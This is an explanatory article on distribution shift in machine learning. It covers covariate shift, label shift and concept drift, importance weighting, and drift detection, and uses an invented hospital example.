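# Generalising to unseen domains: covariate shift, concept drift, and how domain generalisation differs from domain adaptation

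## Domains, risk and the ways a distribution can change

People often train a machine-learning model on examples from one setting and use it in another, such as a different hospital, a different camera or a later year. Two fields of research deal with this mismatch. In domain adaptation, developers have some data from the new setting and use it to adjust the model. In domain generalisation, they have none and must train the model on data from other settings, without knowing what the new one will look like. The mismatch can greatly reduce accuracy. The survey *Domain Generalization* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which Torralba and Efros trained a classifier to recognise people in one image collection, Caltech101. Its accuracy was 99.6% on Caltech101 and 11.8% on another collection, LabelMe.

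### Inputs, labels and risk

The input X is what the model receives, such as a scan or a patient's record, and the label Y is what it should predict, such as "ill" or "healthy". Statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when learning from examples works, treats each pair of input and label as a random draw from a joint distribution P(X,Y), which assigns a probability to every combination. The input does not always determine the label. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, give the example of guessing a person's sex from height. If 60% of people who are 1.70 metres tall are men, any rule for guessing will be wrong for at least 40% of people of that height.

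A domain is one such joint distribution. For example, a hospital's patients in one period form a domain, and its patients ten years later may form another. A source domain provides labelled data for training, and the target domain is where people will use the model.

A loss function puts a number on each mistake. The simplest, the 0–1 loss, is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of a model f on a domain P is its expected loss there:

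R_P(f) = E_P[loss(f(X), Y)]

With the 0–1 loss, the risk is the error rate. The expectation is taken over P, so the same model can have a different risk in each domain.

A small invented hospital makes this concrete. The only input is age, young or old, and 20% of patients are old. Illness has probability 0.1 among the young and 0.6 among the old. Multiplying gives the whole joint distribution:

| | Ill | Healthy | All |
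|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Old | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| All | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The rule "old means ill" is wrong about young patients who are ill (0.08) and old patients who are healthy (0.08), so its risk is 0.16. The rule "nobody is ill" is wrong about every ill patient, so its risk is 0.20. The only other rules possible with this input are "everybody is ill", with a risk of 0.80, and "young means ill", with a risk of 0.84. No rule that uses age alone can therefore have a risk below 0.16 in this hospital. In general, the Bayes classifier, which picks the more probable label at each input, has the lowest possible risk under 0–1 loss.

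### Why training error predicts test error, and when it stops doing so

P is unknown, so training uses a sample from it. The average loss on this sample is the training error, or empirical risk, and empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the model that makes it smallest.

It is not obvious that ERM should work. For a single rule that someone fixed in advance, the training error is an average over independent draws from P, and it settles at the true risk as the sample grows. But ERM picks its rule after looking at the data, from among many candidates, and the winner may owe its low training error to luck. Vapnik (1991), in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, gives the condition that rules this out: training error must converge to risk uniformly, over all the candidate rules at once. For rules that sort inputs into two classes he bounds the gap. With probability at least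 1 − η, every candidate rule f satisfies

R_P(f) < training error of f + √[ (h(ln(2n/h) + 1) − ln η) / n ]

where n is the number of training examples and h is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of rules is: the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Linear rules on nine measurements have a VC dimension of ten. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the square root then comes to about 0.094, and with a million examples to about 0.012.

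The bound holds for any distribution P, known or not, provided that the training and test data share it. Vapnik assumes that inputs are drawn independently from a "fixed but unknown" P(X), and labels from a P(Y|X) that is also fixed and unknown. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf list independence and a fixed distribution among the assumptions of the standard theory and say where each fails. Independence fails in drug discovery, where chemists choose by hand which compounds to test. The assumption of a fixed distribution fails whenever training and test data differ in kind.

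What happens to the guarantee in that second case is a matter of arithmetic. If the target domain is Q and the source is P, then

R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + [R_Q(f) − R_P(f)]

Training error controls the first term. More source data shrink the square root in Vapnik's bound but do not affect the bracket, so a model with a near-perfect score on a million source examples may still have any error rate on the target. A test set held out from the source data does not reveal the problem, because it also comes from P.

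Often there are several source domains, such as the records of five hospitals. The simplest approach, pooled training, merges them into one set and runs ERM on it. This is the standard baseline for more elaborate methods, and *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) calls it simply ERM. The merged set behaves like a sample from a mixture of the sources in proportion to their sizes, so the guarantee covers that mixture but not each hospital separately. For example, if two hospitals supply 9,000 and 1,000 records, a model that is always right in the first and right half the time in the second has a pooled error of only 5%.

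### Two ways to split the joint distribution

To say how two domains differ, it helps to split the joint distribution into factors. There are two ways to do it:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

The first factorisation combines the distribution of inputs with the probability of each label given the input. In the hospital, 20% of patients are old, and the probability of illness is 0.6 for old patients and 0.1 for the others. The second combines the overall frequency of each label with the distribution of inputs given that label. Here, 20% of patients are ill, 60% of the ill are old (0.12/0.20), and 10% of the healthy are old (0.08/0.80). The figures 0.6 and 0.1 appear in both only because the hospital happens to have as many old patients as ill ones.

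The three standard kinds of change each concern one of these factors:

- Covariate shift: P(X) differs between source and target while P(Y|X) stays the same.
- Concept drift: P(Y|X) differs between training and use, over time or between places.
- Label shift: P(Y) differs while P(X|Y) stays the same.

Which factor is likely to stay the same depends on how the data are generated. Amos Storkey gives the example of predicting lung cancer risk from smoking habits in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke but not the risk for someone whose habits stay the same, so covariate shift is a sensible description. In diagnosis, by contrast, the disease being predicted causes the symptoms, as Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues point out in *A unifying view on dataset shift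 in classification* (2012). When a disease becomes more common, P(Y) rises but the symptoms it produces can stay the same, which is label shift.

The three kinds can overlap. Suppose a specialist clinic has the same age mix as the hospital among ill patients and among healthy patients, but half of its patients are ill. By definition this is label shift. Of the clinic's patients, 35% are old (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1), and the probability of illness is 0.86 among the old and 0.31 among the young, compared with 0.6 and 0.1 at the hospital. P(Y|X) has therefore changed too, so the case also counts as concept drift. "Old means ill" is still the best rule, but its risk rises from 0.16 to 0.25. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) makes the general point that P(Y|X) can change under label shift.

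Covariate shift and label shift can coincide too, though only in special cases. If every old patient were ill and every young one healthy, a hospital with more old patients would also have more ill ones, but P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) would both stay the same. Because of this overlap, *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), a study of methods that estimate how common a class is, also requires P(X|Y) to change in its definition of covariate shift.

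Sometimes the shift comes from how people collect the training data, even though the underlying population hasn't changed. If a study recruits patients by age, it changes P(X) but not P(Y|X), which gives covariate shift. If it recruits equal numbers of ill and healthy people, it changes P(Y) but not P(X|Y), which gives label shift. This is the clinic example in reverse, with the balanced sample as the source and the ordinary hospital as the target. Machine-learning practitioners deliberately balance classes in this way when one class is rare. If the chance of entering the sample depends on both age and illness, P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) may both change.

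Both factors of a split can change at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues (2012) considered such combined changes rarer than the simple kinds and, at the time, impossible to solve. Two hospitals can easily differ both in which patients they see and in what a given test result means, so it seems safer to treat the pure cases as idealisations than as descriptions of real changes.

### The same words with other meanings

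Out-of-distribution generalisation means keeping the risk low on data from a distribution other than the training distribution, whichever factor has changed. The change itself is called dataset shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues define as any difference between the joint distributions in training and in use.

Definitions also vary between papers, so readers have to check them each time. Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected the uses current in 2012 and found one paper that used "covariate shift" to mean a change in P(Y|X), which most authors hold fixed when they use the term. They proposed a common vocabulary, but it did not end the disagreement. In *A Primer on Domain Adaptation*, Lemberger and Panico (2020) still list the lack of agreed terms among the reasons newcomers find the field confusing. By 2022, when *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* reviewed methods for detecting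 drift, more terms and types of drift had come into use.

The term "concept drift" causes the most confusion. The definition above requires only that P(Y|X) differ. Moreno-Torres and colleagues prefer "concept shift" and, where the inputs determine the label, also require that P(X) stay the same. Lemberger and Panico do the same, and reserve "drift" for changes that depend on time. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review of work on data streams, defines the term as any change in the joint distribution over time, including a pure covariate shift.

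Other terms are also used inconsistently. Zhou and colleagues use "label shift" to mean a change in the set of possible labels, as when a system must tell apart people who were not in its training data. They use "domain shift" for any difference between source and target distributions, whereas Storkey reserves it for a change of measurement, such as new units or different lighting. *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) describes a domain by P(X) alone, which cannot express that two domains share their inputs but differ in their labels. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2021) treats domain generalisation and out-of-distribution generalisation as the same thing. It is more informative to use the second term for the aim and the first for the attempt to reach it from source domains alone.

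### What the learner holds, and when

Describing a problem requires stating both the kind of shift and what data the learner has. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz distinguish the two main settings, domain adaptation and domain generalisation, by their training inputs. In both, the learner has labelled examples from one or more source domains. In domain adaptation, it also has unlabelled examples from the target domain and, in some versions, a few labelled ones. In domain generalisation, it has no target examples until the model is in use.

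Test-time adaptation falls between domain generalisation and domain adaptation. The model is trained without target data, then adjusted using the unlabelled inputs it receives in use. *Tent* (2020) introduced a version that needs only the trained model and those inputs. It lowers the entropy of the model's predictions, which makes them more confident. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), a survey, describes test-time adaptation methods as leaving source training unchanged. Test-time training, an older related approach, does change source training by adding a second task that needs no labels, so training on that task can continue in use. In their comparison of settings, Zhou and colleagues list test-time training as having access to only a small amount of target input, such as a single example or a small batch.

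| Setting | Source labels | Target inputs | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | Before training | In use, from the same distribution as the training data | No separate ones: source and target are the same domain |
| Domain adaptation | Before training | A sample, before the model goes into use | None, or a few before the model goes into use |
| Domain generalisation | Before training, usually from several domains | Only in use, for prediction | Never |
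| Test-time adaptation | Before training | Only in use, for prediction and for adjusting the model | Never |

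## Covariate shift: the inputs change and the rule does not

In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. "Covariate" is a statistician's word for an input variable. Hidetoshi Shimodaira coined the term "covariate shift" for the title of his 2000 paper, *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. His examples were sample surveys and designed experiments, in which the way the researcher chooses cases makes the inputs' distribution different from that in the whole population.

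Let p(x) be the probability of input x in the source P, and q(x) its probability in the target Q (for continuous inputs, these are densities). P(y|x) is the same in both, so we use one symbol for it.

### From source risk to target risk

Under this assumption, developers can estimate the risk on the target without any target labels. The derivation takes three lines and begins with the definition of risk:

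R_Q(f) = Σ_x Σ_y q(x) P(y|x) loss(f(x), y)

The assumption enters here, because it lets the source's P(y|x) stand in for the target's. The next line multiplies and divides by p(x):

R_Q(f) = Σ_x Σ_y p(x) [q(x)/p(x)] P(y|x) loss(f(x), y)

Since p(x)P(y|x) is the joint distribution of the source, the double sum is an expectation over the source:

R_Q(f) = E_P[w(X) loss(f(X), Y)], where w(x) = q(x)/p(x)

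The ratio w(x) is the importance weight, so an input twice as common in the target as in the source counts double. Developers replace the expectation with an average over the labelled source examples, multiply each example's loss by its weight, and choose the model with the lowest weighted average loss.

Dividing by p(x) requires the source to give positive probability to every input that can occur in the target. In other words, the support of the source must contain the support of the target.

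### The hospital example with older patients

Suppose the source is the invented hospital, where 20% of patients are old, and the target is a geriatric ward where 90% are. The probability of illness is still 0.6 for old patients and 0.1 for young ones. The weights are 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 for young patients and 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 for old ones. The four possible rules then compare as follows:

| Rule | Risk in the hospital | Risk in the ward |
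|---|---|---|
| Nobody is ill | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Everybody is ill | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Old means ill | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Young means ill | 0.84 | 0.63 |

We can compute the right-hand column from the hospital's records and the two weights alone. For "old means ill", errors on young and old patients each contribute 0.08 to the hospital risk of 0.16, so the weighted sum is 0.08 × 0.125 + 0.08 × 4.5 = 0.37.

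Whether weighting changes the choice of rule depends on which rules are available. If developers can use only a constant rule, "nobody is ill" has the lower error rate on the unweighted records (0.20, against 0.80 for "everyone is ill") but the higher one in the ward (0.55 against 0.45). Weighting the records leads developers to choose "everyone is ill" instead. If they can also use age, "old means ill" has the lowest error rate with or without weights.

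Its risk still more than doubles, and weighting cannot prevent this. Age predicts illness poorly among old patients, so any rule errs on at least 40% of them, and the ward has many more such patients. A rise in error after covariate shift therefore does not by itself mean that the model has learned the wrong rule.

The same thing happens with continuous inputs. In the collection edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, Kanamori and Shimodaira fit a straight line to data from the curve y = −x + x³ plus noise. The source inputs are normally distributed around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the target inputs around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.3. No straight line matches the curve everywhere, so the best line depends on where the inputs lie. It has a slope of +0.5 in the source and −0.73 in the target. Using the source line in the target would add about 0.20 to the mean squared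 error, more than twice the variance of the noise (0.09). Kanamori and Shimodaira fitted a weighted line to 100 source points, and it was close to the line they fitted to 100 target points.

### When the model class contains the right rule

A model family is well specified if it contains the true P(Y|X) and misspecified otherwise. Shimodaira proved that, as the sample grows, the density ratio is the best weight for a misspecified family, while equal weights are best for a well-specified one. He studied maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. This is empirical risk minimisation with the loss −log p(y|x).

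Tian (2024) proves in *Lecture 3* that the right parameters are the same in both domains. At each input x, the true label probabilities give the lowest expected loss, so they also give the lowest average loss over inputs, whether the average uses p(x) or q(x). Weights matter only when the model can do well at some inputs only by making errors at others.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extended this result to finite samples and to all competing methods. They bounded the excess risk, meaning the target risk of the fitted model minus the lowest target risk in the family. With n source examples, maximum likelihood without weights has an excess risk of order

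Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n

Here I_S and I_T are Fisher information matrices. I_S measures how precisely the source inputs determine the parameters, and I_T measures how much an error in the parameters increases the target loss. The trace, Tr, combines them into one number. Ge and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor, even if it is given q(x).

Suppose a linear regression has d independent features with mean 0 and variance 1 in the source, and the target shifts their means by a vector α but leaves the variances unchanged. The trace is then d + |α|². With 100 features, each shifted by half a standard deviation, the trace rises from 100 to 125, so about a quarter more source data would make up for the shift.

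Ge and colleagues found cases with misspecified families in which unweighted maximum likelihood gives the wrong parameters however much data it has, while the weighted version finds the best ones. Their guarantee for weighting requires an upper limit on w(x), which unweighted maximum likelihood does not need.

This result may not apply to large modern models, although Ge and colleagues argue that such models are expressive enough to be approximately well specified. Their theorem covers model families with a fixed number of parameters and requires a minimum sample size. For logistic regression with 100 features, the threshold in their proof is on the order of 100 million examples even without any shift, though they say fewer may be enough. They also cite work by Ma and co-workers showing that unweighted training is provably suboptimal for kernel methods, a flexible class of models without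 a fixed number of parameters. A network that can represent almost any rule may have more in common with that class than with logistic regression.

The contributors to the 2009 collection disagreed on the same question. Storkey argued that a change in P(X) should not affect the prediction for a given x, and that weighting mainly saves computation because a simple model then needs to fit only the region that matters. In reply to this kind of criticism, Sugiyama argued that very complex models have high variance, so developers have to compare simple candidates with complex ones. Some of the candidates will be misspecified, and ordinary cross-validation on source data misjudges those, so he considered weights indispensable for choosing a model. Gretton reported that with plenty of data and careful cross-validation, weighting made little difference and did not always help. He saw larger gains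 when there was another reason to use a simple model, such as the need to interpret it. Gretton's remark is informal, but it fits the theory well, because weights help most when the model is too simple for the data.

### Weights in large neural networks

Neural networks often have enough parameters to classify every training example correctly. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested how importance weighting affects such networks. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each, with relative class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the class weights clearly changed how many test images the network labelled as dogs, but this effect had disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image. Networks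 with the same class weights but different random starting points agreed 78% of the time. The two figures are not quite comparable, since the first uses majority votes over nine runs, but they suggest that changing the class weights affected the labels no more than changing the random starting point did.

The effect of importance weights fades because, once a network separates the training data, it can lower its loss on every example by scaling up its outputs, so it no longer has to trade one example against another. At a confident correct prediction the loss is roughly e^(−m), where m is the margin by which the network gets the example right. Multiplying the loss by 256 has the same effect as subtracting ln 256, about 5.5, from m, and this fixed amount stops mattering as m grows without limit. For linear networks, earlier theory shows that training converges towards the boundary with the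 widest gap between the classes, which depends on where the examples lie and not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a formal account of the fading effect.

The effect of importance weights depends a good deal on how the network is trained. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restored part of the effect, while dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. The weights still had an effect after 1,000 passes in a residual network if it used batch normalisation, which rescales its internal signals. For BERT, a language model, the effect took more than 100 passes to settle, whereas developers usually fine-tune it for three or four. Weights can therefore influence a network that stops training early. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine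 Learning* (2024) reports similar theoretical findings that, in training of finite length, weights affect generalisation through the margin and the balance between source and target.

These experiments weighted examples by label, as one would for label shift, rather than by input. The argument about separable data applies to any positive weights, so the result probably also holds for weights that depend on the input, but the experiments did not test this.

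Importance weights can have little effect on a large network even when the network does not contain the right rule for the target. When Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels, the network fitted the data, including the wrong labels, and the weights still had almost no effect. A well-specified model does not need weights because its unweighted fit is already right for the target, whereas in an overparameterised network the weights may fail to work whether the fit on the target is good or bad.

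### Inputs that the source never produces

Suppose developers train an image classifier on photographs of animals and use it on pencil sketches. Almost no sketch has the same pixels as any possible photograph. For a typical sketch, p(x) is therefore zero or close to it, so the weight is undefined or enormous. For the training photographs, q(x) is close to zero, so every labelled example gets a weight near zero.

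Averaging the weights over the source reveals when the support condition fails. If the condition holds, the average is exactly 1, since Σ p(x) × q(x)/p(x) = Σ q(x) = 1. In the hospital example, it is 0.8 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 4.5 = 1. If the hospital had admitted only young patients, their weight would be 0.1/1 = 0.1, and so would the average. The missing 0.9 is the share of old patients in the ward, and the hospital's records would contain no data on old patients.

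The covariate shift assumption is also of little use in such a case. If no input occurs in both domains, no input can have different label probabilities in the two, so the definition holds trivially. Ben-David constructed an extreme example for the collection edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the label depends only on the hundredth decimal digit. The source contains only numbers labelled 1, and the target only numbers labelled 0. No threshold rule can distinguish the two sets of inputs, and P(Y|X) is the same in both domains. Yet a rule that always predicts 1 makes no errors in the source and is wrong on every input in the target.

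Real photographs and sketches are an easier case than this. A sketch of a dog has roughly a dog's outline, so the two domains could overlap when images are described by shape, even if they don't overlap in pixels. But relying on that overlap requires a further assumption about which features matter, which is not part of the covariate shift assumption.

### A few examples with large weights

Even when the supports overlap, weighting can make estimates very unstable. Suppose the developers use 1,000 labelled hospital records to estimate the risk of "old means ill" in the ward. The weighted estimate is correct on average, but almost all of it comes from the small group of old healthy patients, each of whom counts 4.5 times. Its standard error is about 0.039, compared with 0.015 for an estimate from 1,000 labelled ward patients. The 1,000 weighted records give about as precise an estimate as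 157 labelled ward patients would.

The problem grows quickly with the number of inputs. The average squared weight, which roughly measures how much weighting increases the variance, is 4.1 in the hospital example. For normally distributed features whose means move by α, as in the regression example above, it is e^(|α|²). If each feature moves by half a standard deviation, that is about 148 with 20 features and about 7 × 10¹⁰ with 100. Under the same shift, unweighted maximum likelihood needed only a quarter more data, provided the model was correct.

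Shimodaira's remedy was to use w(x)^λ as the weight, with λ between 0 (no weighting) and 1 (full weighting). In the straight-line example, he and Kanamori chose λ = 0.56 by a criterion that estimates the expected loss on the target. Partial weighting reduces the variance but brings back some of the bias. If the hospital's developers had to pick a constant rule, any λ below about 0.77 would still lead them to "nobody is ill", the wrong choice for the ward. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) argues against relying on a single λ, because the final predictions then do not reflect the uncertainty about how much correction is right.

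Another approach is to compute the weights on fewer features. If only five of the 100 features bear on the label and the model uses only those, the weights need to correct only for them, and the average squared weight falls to about 3.5. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) develops a version of this that first learns a compact representation that keeps what is useful for prediction, then computes weights on that representation. Ignoring a shift that matters for prediction causes bias, while weighting for one that doesn't adds needless risk, and it is difficult to tell the two apart using source labels alone.

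### The choice of input variables

Whether a change counts as covariate shift depends partly on which variables the developers record. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) consider a hidden factor whose distribution differs between domains. If the factor affects the label only through the recorded inputs, P(Y|X) stays the same. If it directly affects both the inputs and the label, P(Y|X) can change too, so the shift can look like concept drift even though it would be covariate shift if the factor were recorded.

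This suggests recording as much as possible, but every extra variable makes overlap harder to achieve. Suppose the ward uses a scanner that the hospital doesn't have. If the scanner model is one of the inputs, no hospital record matches any ward patient and the weights are undefined. If the developers leave it out, the weights are defined, but the same reading may mean different things in the two places. The developers can't tell from the source data which choice is better, because it contains no readings from the ward's scanner.

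### How developers obtain the weights, and what they need for it

The derivation treats p(x) and q(x) as known, but in practice developers have to estimate their ratio from samples. *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift* proposes estimating the ratio directly. The more obvious method, estimating each density and dividing, tends to work badly according to the paper, because estimating a density is itself a hard problem.

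One way to estimate the weights is to train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. With equal numbers of each, the odds that an input comes from the target equal its weight. For example, if 90% of ward patients and 20% of hospital patients are old, then 82% of the old patients in an equal pool come from the ward, which gives odds of 0.9 to 0.2, or a weight of 4.5. Photographs and sketches are easy to tell apart, so a classifier would give them odds near zero or infinity. More generally, Ben-David cautions that no finite sample guarantees a reliable estimate of the weights unless one restricts the possible distributions.

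All these methods need a sample of target inputs. Domain adaptation methods can also use such a sample to bound the target error in other ways. In domain generalisation there is no such sample, so q(x) is unknown. Developers can still use unweighted maximum likelihood with a correct model, because it does not use q(x), but its error on the target depends on q(x) and is therefore also unknown. Another option is to guard against the worst weighting in a range the developers specify.

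Developers restricted to a constant rule cannot tell from the hospital's records which one to choose. "Everybody is ill" is the better rule if more than 80% of future patients are old, and "nobody is ill" is better if fewer are. The records show how often old patients fall ill, but not what share of patients in an unseen ward will be old, so the developers cannot compute the weights.

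## Concept drift: the relation between input and label changes

Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), so the same input can require a different prediction. For example, a new treatment may lower the risk of an illness, or two hospitals may apply different criteria for the same diagnosis. Importance weighting does not solve this problem, because the source labels still reflect the old relation.

The term "concept drift" comes from research in the 1980s on programs that learn from one example at a time. A "concept" was a rule for deciding which objects belong to a class. In 1986 Jeffrey Schlimmer and Richard Granger described STAGGER, a program that could adapt when the rule changed, for example from "small and red" to "green or circular". Ten years later Gerhard Widmer and Miroslav Kubat linked such changes to a hidden context, a factor that affects the label but is not among the inputs. Later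 authors described the change in terms of probabilities. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) reports that a 2014 survey by João Gama and co-workers treated the concept as the relation between inputs and labels. In 2016 Geoffrey Webb and co-workers proposed ways to measure how large a drift is and how long it lasts.

### The hospital example when old patients become healthier

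Suppose the ages of the invented hospital's patients stay the same, but the probability of illness among the old falls from 0.6 to 0.3, perhaps because of a new vaccine. Among the young it is still 0.1. The four possible rules then compare as follows:

| Rule | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|
| Old means ill | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Nobody is ill | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Everybody is ill | 0.80 | 0.86 |
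| Young means ill | 0.84 | 0.78 |

"Old means ill" is now wrong about young patients who are ill (0.08) and about the 70% of old patients who are healthy (0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14). "Nobody is ill" has become the best rule, with a risk of 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.14. When P(X) stays the same, the change in risk is

R_Q(f) − R_P(f) = Σ_x p(x) Σ_y [P_Q(y|x) − P_P(y|x)] loss(f(x), y)

The increase in error here comes only from old patients. They make up 0.2 of all patients, and the chance that the rule is wrong about one of them rises by 0.3, so the overall error rises by 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Every importance weight is 1 because the distribution of ages has not changed, so weighted training would still choose "old means ill".

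No test on the inputs alone can detect this change. The distribution of ages is the same before and after, so a test that uses only ages will raise an alarm exactly as often as if nothing had changed. Monitoring the model's predictions does not help either, because the model computes them from age and so labels 20% of patients as ill in both periods.

### Real and virtual drift

Researchers who work on data streams call a change in P(Y|X) real drift and a change in P(X) alone virtual drift, which is another name for covariate shift. *Neighborhood density estimation using space-partitioning based hashing schemes* (2025) illustrates the difference with someone who reads the news. The drift is real if the reader's interests change while the mix of articles stays the same, and virtual if only the mix changes.

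The distinction is usually drawn to decide whether a model needs to adapt. *McDiarmid Drift Detection Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2017) follows Gama and co-workers in saying that real drift makes the boundary between classes obsolete, so the model has to change, whereas virtual drift leaves the boundary where it was. Both claims have exceptions. If the rate of illness among the old fell only from 0.6 to 0.55, P(Y|X) would have changed, but "old means ill" would still be the best rule. Virtual drift can also change which constant rule is best, as it did in the geriatric ward.

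Authors disagree about these terms too, as *Theory and Practice of Quality Assurance for Machine Learning Systems* (2022) points out. *Learning under Concept Drift* says that P(X) and P(Y|X) change together in many applications, so a definition of real drift that requires P(X) to stay fixed would exclude many cases. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) defines real drift by P(X|Y) instead, which can reverse the classification. By this definition, the label shift between the hospital and the specialist clinic counts as virtual drift, although it also changes P(Y|X). Both terms also have many synonyms. *A Systems Theoretic Approach to Online Machine Learning* (2024) lists "sampling shift", "temporary drift" and "feature change" for virtual drift, and "class drift" and "conditional change" for real drift.

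### Speed, recurrence and place

Drift also varies in how it unfolds over time. *DenDrift* (2021), a study of how computers on a network behave, describes three common patterns. In sudden drift, a new stable state replaces the old one at once. In gradual drift, the data alternate between the two states for a while. In incremental drift, the data pass through temporary states between the old one and the new one. For example, a hospital would see sudden drift if it switched to a new diagnostic test on a fixed date, and gradual drift if its doctors adopted the test one by one.

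In recurring drift, an earlier relation returns. For example, a fever may be a sign of influenza more often in winter than in summer, every year. *Learning from Data Streams* does not count such regular changes as drift, because they are predictable and therefore part of the concept. If the inputs include the month, a single P(Y|X) can cover the whole year. Otherwise, the month is a hidden context, and P(Y|X) changes with it.

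When the relation between input and label changes over time, labels for recent patients usually arrive eventually, so developers can notice that a model is getting worse and retrain it. If the relation instead differs between regions, the difference is present from the model's first day at a new hospital, and developers have no labelled patients from that hospital unless they collect some.

### How stream learners detect drift and retrain

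A stream learner predicts the label of each example as it arrives and receives the correct label afterwards. Many stream learners monitor their own errors. The Drift Detection Method, which Gama and co-workers published in 2004, tracks the error rate e over the n labelled examples so far and its standard deviation s = √(e(1 − e)/n). It also stores e_min and s_min, the values of e and s when e + s was lowest. It issues a warning when e + s reaches e_min + 2s_min and declares drift at e_min + 3s_min. The system then replaces the model with a new one trained on the examples since the warning.

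Suppose the hospital has labels for 10,000 patients from before the change, and "old means ill" was wrong about 16% of them. Then s_min is about 0.0037, so the alarm threshold is about 0.171. After the change, the rule is wrong about 22% of new patients, but the running average rises slowly because it includes the earlier 10,000. If errors occur at exactly their expected rates, the warning comes after about 670 new patients and the alarm after about 1,430. The new model then trains on the roughly 760 patients between the warning and the alarm. About 150 of them are old, enough that the model will almost certainly learn the new rule.

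Training on all the records would take much longer to adapt. The system would keep the rule "old means ill" until about 5,000 new patients had arrived, because until then more than half of the old patients in the merged data would be ill. The system could instead train only on a window of recent examples, but short windows are unreliable. A window of 25 patients contains about five old ones, and even after the change there is a 16% chance that at least three of those five are ill, in which case the system goes back to the outdated rule.

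All these methods need labels from after the change. The alarm in the example requires 1,430 confirmed diagnoses, and if confirmation takes a year, the alarm comes a year later. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) states that labels for direct monitoring are available in only a few applications. It also cites theorems showing that, in general, unlabelled data cannot be used to predict how much a model has deteriorated. The data behind *DenDrift*, from the security company F-Secure, had no class labels, so the study covered only virtual drift.

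Mougan and colleagues propose monitoring each input's contribution to the model's predictions, as well as the predictions themselves. This can reveal changes in how the inputs relate to one another, but the contributions depend only on the inputs and the existing model, so a pure change in P(Y|X) does not affect them. In an example from an earlier paper with the same main title, *Explanation Shift* (2022), Y is a + αX₁ + βX₂ plus noise, and α and β swap places after the change. If X₁ and X₂ are independent with the same distribution, neither P(X) nor P(Y) changes, so even separate samples of new inputs and new labels would not reveal the drift. The paper finds different contributions only by fitting a second model to new inputs paired with their labels.

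Labels alone do not always show which kind of change has occurred. In the geriatric ward, covariate shift raises the error of "old means ill" from 0.16 to 0.37, so an error monitor would raise an alarm, but retraining would produce the same rule. Concept drift can also reduce the error. If illness among the old rose from 0.6 to 0.9, the error of "old means ill" would fall from 0.16 to 0.10. To tell the kinds apart, developers have to compare labels at the same inputs, for example by checking old and young patients separately. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) gives formal tests for changes in P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X), which make this comparison possible with many inputs at once.

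### When an unrecorded variable changes

The fall in illness among the old could have another cause. Suppose half of the hospital's old patients smoke and none of the young do. The probability of illness is 0.9 for old smokers and 0.3 for old non-smokers, which averages to the 0.6 in the records. If smoking then disappears, the probability for old patients falls to 0.3.

With age as the only input, this is the concept drift calculated above. With age and smoking as inputs, it is covariate shift, because the probability of illness within each group stays the same and only the sizes of the groups change:

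| Group | Share before | Share after | Probability of illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Old smokers | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Old non-smokers | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Developers who record smoking would choose the rule "old smokers are ill". Its risk is 0.08 + 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.12 before the change and 0.08 + 0.06 = 0.14 afterwards, and it is still the best rule then. They can estimate its risk after the change without new labels by giving old non-smokers a weight of 2 and old smokers a weight of 0. In this case, recording one extra variable removes the need to detect drift and retrain.

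The extra variable would not help in the reverse case, where the source hospital has no smokers and the target has many, because the support condition fails. Developers also have to know which variable to record, and they cannot tell from the source data that a factor is missing if it has never varied there.

### What attributing a loss assumes

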